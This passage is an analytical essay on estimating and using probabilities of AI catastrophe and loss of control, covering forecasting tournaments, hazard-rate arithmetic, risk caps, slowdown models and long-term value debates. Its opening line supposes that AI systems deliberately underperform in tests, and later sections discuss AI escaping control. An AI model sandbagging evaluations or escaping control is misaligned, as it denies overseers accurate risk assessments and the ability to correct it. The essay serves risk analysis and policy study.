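- If AI systems deliberately underperform in tests, every scenario that relies on those tests will understate the risk at once.

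Researchers tested the method on cyberattacks over the next 12 months. They think it could also work for loss of control, but don't claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, so it may not cover gradual disempowerment.

Some researchers think it is too early to combine the parts of a forecast into one probability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the evidence for each property an AI system would need to escape control. It gives no overall probability because nobody has validated a model of how the properties combine, or shown that having all of them would be enough.

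A forecaster who multiplies uncertain parts must also choose which average to report. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates let each part vary over a wide range and arrived at a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. Bates argues that the mean is misleading, since we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Readers disputed the paper's use of the geometric mean. For hazards of 0.1% and 5%, the geometric mean is 0.7%, while the ordinary mean is 2.55%. A forecaster who thinks the two hazards equally likely should use 2.55% as the risk for the coming year, because that is the probability of the event. The geometric mean may still be a reasonable way to combine different people's estimates.

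### What forecasters said in 2022 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In a summary written with the institute, Hadshar reports that the tournament included 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records on shorter-term questions. Participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Since nobody could check a forecast for 2100, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

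The institute asked similar questions in May and June 2026 and published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. This time it described two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. In both surveys, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median forecasts for AI.

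| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters (2022) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts (2022) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters (2022) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts (2022) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, experts, slow progress (2026) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Catastrophe, experts, rapid progress (2026) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

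Because the forecasts cover several dates, we can convert them to hazard rates. With rapid progress, the 2026 medians imply about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year after that. So the experts expect the danger to last for generations, unlike the short, intense takeoff period in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

A catastrophe in these surveys may still be recoverable. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses pandemic forecasts to show how to infer the share of catastrophes that would end in extinction. If forecasters gave the same probability to a pandemic and to extinction by pandemic, that would imply every pandemic causes extinction. In the 2022 forecasts for AI, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 25% of the probability of catastrophe among experts and 18% among superforecasters. Applying these shares to the 10% probability of catastrophe from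 2026 gives an extinction risk of about 2%. This is only a rough guide, because it mixes medians from different groups and leaves out permanent disempowerment, which neither catastrophe question covered. The tournament also counted any population below 5,000 as extinct, so its definition is a quasi-extinction threshold.

The forecasters' early results don't show which group to trust about extinction. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, while experts had given 8.6%. Across all subjects,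 though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views on existential risk.

The underestimate may still matter. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Those who now expect artificial general intelligence sooner than they did in 2022 should presumably have raised their overall extinction forecasts.

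Larger samples don't necessarily provide more evidence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models a question that an earlier survey had asked 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The models' median was 10%, with a range of only 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing what people have written, including published surveys, so their agreement should not count as 241 separate opinions. The question gave no deadline, so neither median can be converted to a hazard rate.

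### The same evidence over a thousand years

Like Ord's estimates, the forecasts for 2100 do not determine the risk in later centuries. The experts' 3% forecast from 2022 is equally consistent with three models of the hazard after 2100. If the danger ends in 2100, the probability of extinction over 1,000 years is also 3%. If the hazard continues at the same rate, that probability is about 32%. If the hazard doubles every century after 2100, extinction within the 1,000 years is almost certain.

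Sepulveda-Jimenez (2026) used three kinds of model to estimate the probability of an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation within 1,000 years. One has a temporary "time of perils", another is a Markov chain with competing risks, and in the third the hazard depends on how AI capability and governance develop. The paper fitted them to the tournament's extinction forecasts and took the natural background risk from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. The median probability of collapse ranged from about 0.01 to 0.49. Most of this spread came from the choice of model, and the spread was wider than the uncertainty within any one model.

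The analysis also included a parameter for how closely the forecasters' "extinction" corresponds to the model's "collapse". Fitting the model to the forecasts barely changed this parameter from its assumed starting value, so the forecasts provided almost no information about it. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single long-term figure mainly reflects the modeller's structural assumptions.

### Are such numbers fit for policy?

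Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not rely on probabilities of extinction from AI. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record, and AI forecasters have none of these. They point out that the upper quartile of the tournament's AI experts (12%) was at least 100 times the lower quartile of its superforecasters. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field. They argue that governments must justify restrictions on people's freedom with more than a guess.

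Narayanan and Kapoor's most original argument is that a track record reveals little about how well a forecaster estimates very small risks. They compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who is identical except for never going below 1%. The second forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold, but this would hardly affect their average score, because so few events are that unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart would take around 100 million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and around a trillion with another.

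These numbers depend on scoring all the forecasts together. An evaluator who looked only at events to which the second forecaster had given 1% would need far fewer forecasts. By the zero-event bound, if about 300 such independent events all failed to happen, 1% would be too high. Forecasters could run this test on rare but recoverable events, such as serious failures of particular AI systems. It would show whether someone generally exaggerates small risks, but not whether they were right about extinction.

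A reader commenting under the essay objects that uncertainty about the risk also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how they know this. They also recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader replies that policies should also have to work if the risk is high.

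Others defend using numbers because it imposes discipline. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable and can complement scenarios and qualitative predictions. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh accepts that expected values are harder to use when nobody can specify the odds, but argues that giving up cost–benefit analysis would remove a disciplined way to consider how much would be lost through extinction.

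Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a bare figure such as 10% cannot justify a burdensome restriction, especially when equally informed people would say 0.1%. They propose choosing policies that make sense across a range of estimates, but someone must still specify the range and calculate what each policy would do at either end.

Another comment under the essay raises a difficulty with that calculation. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and engineers were certain to deflect it, the probability of impact would be close to zero, but someone would still need to deflect it. Estimates of AI risk have the same ambiguity, because companies already do some safety work as part of making a usable product. A forecaster who gives a low probability may think that AI is harmless, or may expect people to work hard at controlling it. To make the forecast useful for policy, the forecaster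 has to state which safety measures they assumed.

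## Use the estimate to compare policies

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) uses extinction probabilities to sort species into threat categories on its Red List. Criterion E, one of five ways for a species to qualify as threatened, pairs each probability with a time horizon. The last column converts each probability into a constant hazard rate over the shortest permitted horizon.

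| Category | Probability of extinction in the wild | Horizon | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically Endangered | at least 50% | 10 years or three generations | 6.9% a year |
| Endangered | at least 20% | 20 years or five generations | 1.1% a year |
| Vulnerable | at least 10% | 100 years | 0.1% a year |

Where there is a choice of horizon, the longer one applies, up to 100 years. Critically Endangered therefore means a 50% risk of extinction within 90 years for a species with 30-year generations. This is about 0.8% a year, a ninth of the rate for a short-lived species.

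If we applied the criterion to humans, the Endangered threshold would be a 20% risk of extinction within 100 years, because five human generations last longer than a century. The summit survey's median of 25% before 2100 would exceed this threshold if it covered only extinction, but it also covered permanent disempowerment. The 2022 tournament experts' 3% estimate for extinction by 2100 would not put humans in any of the three categories.

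To choose between measures, an analyst has to estimate the risk under each one, because a risk category does not determine what to do. Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2026), in *Three decades of classifying threatened species*, stress that the Red List was never meant to be the only basis for setting conservation priorities. For instance, a low-risk species may depend on continued protection.

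Conservation biologists often compare the relative risks of different options, because an error that affects every option equally may not change their ranking. In simulations by McCarthy and colleagues, short records were more useful for choosing between options than for estimating absolute risks.

Two hypothetical plans reduce a constant hazard. Plan A permanently removes a fifth of it, and plan B removes all of it for ten years and then ends. Over a century, plan A leaves 80% of the cumulative hazard and plan B leaves 90%. Plan A is better whether the hazard is 0.01% or 5% a year, so an error in the hazard's level would not change the ranking. An error in its timing could, because plan B is far better if all the danger falls in the first ten years.

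A ranking also can't show whether the best option is worth its cost. Plan A prevents a catastrophe in about 6 out of 100 futures if the hazard is 0.5% a year, but in only 2 out of 1,000 if it is 0.01%.

### What 1% a month permits

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that the US government cap each company's risk, giving 1% a month as an example. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

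If one company stays at the limit for 18 months, its cumulative hazard is 0.18 and the probability of catastrophe is about 16%. If three companies do so and their hazards add up, the cumulative hazard is 0.54 and the probability is about 42%, close to the 40% in the AI Futures Project's example.

But the group's example takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, and a limit on risk would probably lengthen it. If it took 30 months, the same limit would permit a 59% chance of catastrophe. Keeping the total chance to 40% would require a limit of about 0.57% a month per company. The limit could also vary over time, and the AI Futures Project suggests setting the maximum above the average because the early months should be safer.

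The group prefers a risk limit to a fixed quota for computing power because the limit rewards a company for slowing down only when this makes it safer. A company might also accept a much less efficient algorithm to lower its assessed risk. But the limit depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press them for lower estimates, and a government could use inflated ones to punish a company it disliked. The limit might also do little to encourage safety research that helps only in the long run.

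Nobody could check the assessors against outcomes soon enough. By the 3/n rule, three companies would need a clean record of about 300 company-months, or more than eight years, to show from that record alone that the risk was below 1% per company per month. The systems would have changed many times by then.

Conservationists have a similar problem. Akçakaya and colleagues point out that a species' survival doesn't prove a Red List warning wrong, because the warning may have prompted people to save the species. Researchers can instead test the Red List criteria on data from before a known extinction. One such test showed that the criteria would have identified the passenger pigeon as threatened long before it disappeared from the wild. AI assessors have no past loss of control to test their methods on, but they could practise on simulated companies whose true risk the organisers know.

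### State hazard and step hazard

Slowing AI development can raise or lower the total risk, depending on where the danger comes from. State hazard builds up over time because a deployed system has more chances to cause a catastrophe the longer people use it. Step hazard comes with each advance because nobody yet knows how the new system will behave. Gan compares state hazard to the danger of each day spent high on a mountain, and step hazard to the danger of each stretch climbed.

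In an invented example, a takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. State hazard is 2% a month, which adds up to 0.36, and the step hazard from the advances adds another 0.36. The cumulative hazard is 0.72, so the probability of catastrophe is 51%. At half speed, the takeoff lasts 36 months, so the total state hazard doubles to 0.72 while the step hazard stays at 0.36, and the probability rises to 66%.

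Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if it brings some other benefit. In this example, people would have to use the extra time to cut the hazard by a third just to return to 51%. A complete pause has the same weakness, because existing systems continue to add state hazard. If those systems alone exceed a monthly limit, a company that halts development must still make them safer or withdraw them to comply.

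### Can a regulator limit both risk and delay?

Gan models two promises a regulator might make. The first is a risk ceiling of about 4.9% a month in total, or 1.6% for each of three companies. The second is a deadline that lets each capability milestone arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay might let a rival country take the lead. The full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, so the deadline allows 30.

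The hazard rate in the model is:

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard at the current capability level, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, v is the speed of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Gan treats knowledge as a stock because methods learned on today's models can still make later ones safer. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

The minimum time needed to satisfy the ceiling follows in four steps:

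1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Reducing it to the ceiling takes ln 57, or about 4.05, units of knowledge, which is 5.8 halvings.
3. A lab that devoted all its computing power to safety would gain about 0.236 units a month, so it would need at least 17.2 months.
4. The deadline allows 30 months, so safety research must be at least 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as the scenario assumes.

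If safety research is less productive than this, no policy in the model can keep both promises. Even 57% may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no computing power for developing the final model.

Gan then describes a policy that does work if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The lab does only safety research for the first 12 months, then follows the full-speed development path a year late. Because its computing power doubles every six months, it needs only 12.5% of that power for capability research instead of 50%, and it gives the rest to safety. If safety research is between 57% and 69% as productive as assumed, the model does not show whether any policy can keep both promises.

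At 69% productivity, this policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed benchmark. It reduces the value customers receive from AI services over five years by 13%. Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, but the five-year loss is small because rapid growth puts most of the value in the later years.

The 8% risk under this policy depends on the hazard staying well below the ceiling for most of the 30 months. A lab that stayed at the ceiling throughout would have a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Gan notes that a limit on cumulative hazard would control the total risk directly.

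Better evidence about safety research would let the regulator keep the promises while giving up fewer services. If the regulator could show that safety research was at least as productive as assumed, the policy of this type that gives up the fewest services would need only 7.5 months of safety research at the start. It would give up 4.1% of services over five years and leave a risk of about 8%. At present, the assumed productivity is based on judgement rather than measurement.

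The result also depends on old safety knowledge remaining useful. If half of it became obsolete as capability rose during the takeoff, the 12-month policy would require more productive research than the scenario assumes. This seems a serious possibility, since a method that works on today's models may fail on systems with a different design. Gan also assumes that the lab obeys the rule and that the danger ends with the takeoff.

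### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that the rate of technological growth that minimises cumulative existential risk is typically positive and may be high. If existing technology is dangerous, stopping at the current level leaves people exposed to that danger indefinitely. This seems to be an argument against any slowdown.

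In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) first suppose that the hazard depends only on the level of technology. If civilisation will pass through the same levels anyway, doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each one and so halves the cumulative hazard. But if the hazard never falls far enough at higher levels, eventual catastrophe is certain at either speed.

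The effect of speed is less clear when the advances themselves are dangerous. Let the hazard from advances be proportional to v^ζ, where v is again the speed of progress. The time a civilisation spends on each advance is proportional to 1/v, so the total hazard from a given series of advances is proportional to v^(ζ−1).

| Exponent ζ | What the hazard depends on | Effect of doubling the speed on cumulative hazard |
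|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the level reached | Falls by half |
| 0.5 | Speed, but less than proportionally | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | A fixed risk for each advance | No change |
| 2 | Speed, more than proportionally | Doubles |

An exponent above 1 seems plausible for AI if companies that hurry also skip tests, but nobody has estimated it. The exponent also affects the case for a pause. In Gan's model, an early 12-month pause lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the lab resumes with more computing power and passes through the later levels faster. That calculation uses an exponent of 1. With a higher exponent, the faster progress afterwards could make the pause harmful.

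Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the hazard might eventually fall. As people become richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard might first rise with technology and then fall, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. In an illustrative simulation with a hazard of 0.1% a year today, the probability of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ahead by ten years raises that probability by only about 0.7 percentage points.

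These results concern growth in technology as a whole. The paper gives an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up. If the technology grows with the square root of time, civilisation has a chance of surviving forever, but if it grows with the 1.5th power of time, catastrophe is certain. Slowing AI capabilities while continuing safety research also changes the pace of one without the other, so the case for general growth doesn't count directly against it. The optimistic results also rely on governments responding well to the danger.

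2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the 2025 version, concludes that slowing down is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". But it also quotes the paper's statement that faster growth increases the risk from advances if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Even if the safest growth rate is positive, it may be lower than the current one.

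### How low must the risk be over a long future?

A policy's long-term value depends heavily on the hazard after the period the policy affects. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that if Earth could support 10^16 future lives over the next billion years, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

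Thorstad replies that this tiny change in cumulative risk can require a huge change in the risk per century. A billion years contains 10 million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving them all at a constant risk r, we need:

(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 0.00000001

This gives a risk of about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad's paper gives 1.6). Many of the estimates Thorstad cites for this century are between 15% and 20%, roughly 100,000 times as high. People today may be able to reduce the danger in their own century, but they have much less influence over the next 10 million centuries.

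The benefit of removing this century's risk depends heavily on the risk in later centuries. At a constant 20% risk per century, humanity can expect to complete four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to five, a gain of one century. If the risk is instead 20% this century and zero for the rest of the next million years, removing this century's risk raises the expected number of centuries from 8,000 to 10,000, a gain of 2,000.

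The second case is an extreme version of the main reply to Thorstad, that humanity may be in a temporary "time of perils". The risk does not have to drop to zero at once for this reply to hold. A hazard that starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, as in the earlier example, gives only a 13% chance that catastrophe ever happens. The dispute is therefore about whether there is good reason to expect such a fall.

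The Kuznets curve is one reason to expect the risk to fall. *Summary*, an account of Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, reports that Thorstad considers it the best argument for a time of perils. He objects to an early version by Aschenbrenner, however, because it linked existential risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model avoids this criticism because technology itself raises the hazard in it. But the model shows only that good policy could lower the risk, which might never fall if a government responds badly to AI.

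This disagreement doesn't affect the choice between two AI policies that change only this century's risk, because the one that reduces it more is better whatever happens later. A donor choosing between AI safety and malaria prevention has to make assumptions about later centuries, because they could change the value of AI safety by a factor of thousands. A government has to do the same when choosing between a temporary pause and an institution that would continue to reduce the risk after 2100.

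### What to report with the estimate

IUCN requires anyone who uses Criterion E to document the assumptions, the data and the uncertainty in the data or the model. Its guidance also asks assessors to record the range of plausible categories beside the one they choose. A report that uses an AI forecast to compare policies should similarly state:

- The endpoint. "Irreversible AI takeover" is too vague, because AI systems might gain power in many small steps. The AI Futures Project contrasts an early threshold, when a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data centre, with a late one, when more than a billion people are dead. By the late threshold, governments may long since have lost the power to intervene.
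- The horizon, and what the analyst assumes happens afterwards. Gan's 8% covers only the takeoff period. A policy that delays the final model could look worse over that period and better over a longer one.
- The structure of the model. The report should specify which states are absorbing, how much of the hazard comes from states and how much from steps, and whether failures share causes.
- The uncertainty in each parameter, including which numbers are measurements and which are judgements. If one judgement determines several parameters, the analyst should vary them together.
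- The ranking of the options under at least one other plausible structure.

The last item can change a recommendation even when the first estimate looks decisive. Gan compared several rules under ten versions of the safety technology, which differed, for example, in when research was most productive. Reserving fixed minimum shares of computing power for safety and customers lowered the probability of catastrophe in every version, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The risk ceiling lowered it by as much as 74 points in one version but raised it by 24 in another. A regulator who looked only at the most favourable version would choose the ceiling, but one unsure of the technology might prefer the fixed shares.

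Companies' incentives are part of the structure too. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on what they call conditional doom risk reverses at a critical market size. Leaving the market out of a forecast could therefore lead to the wrong policy on resources.

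The 18-month example can serve as a small test. The columns below all start from the same 51% risk at full speed but differ in the assumed source of the hazard. In the last row, extra safety research during the slowdown reduces the hazard by 40%. All the numbers are invented.

| Policy | Half state, half step | All state | All step, exponent 1 | All step, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 51% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
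| Half speed, no extra safety research | 66% | 76% | 51% | 30% |
| Half speed, with extra safety research | 48% | 58% | 35% | 19% |

Adding safety research to the slowdown helps in every column, so an analyst could recommend the research without knowing which structure is right. The decision to slow down at all is harder, because half speed with extra research is better than full speed in three columns but worse in the one where all the hazard comes from existing systems. An analyst who recommends the slowdown would have to explain why that structure is unlikely, or show that the research would reduce the hazard by more than half.
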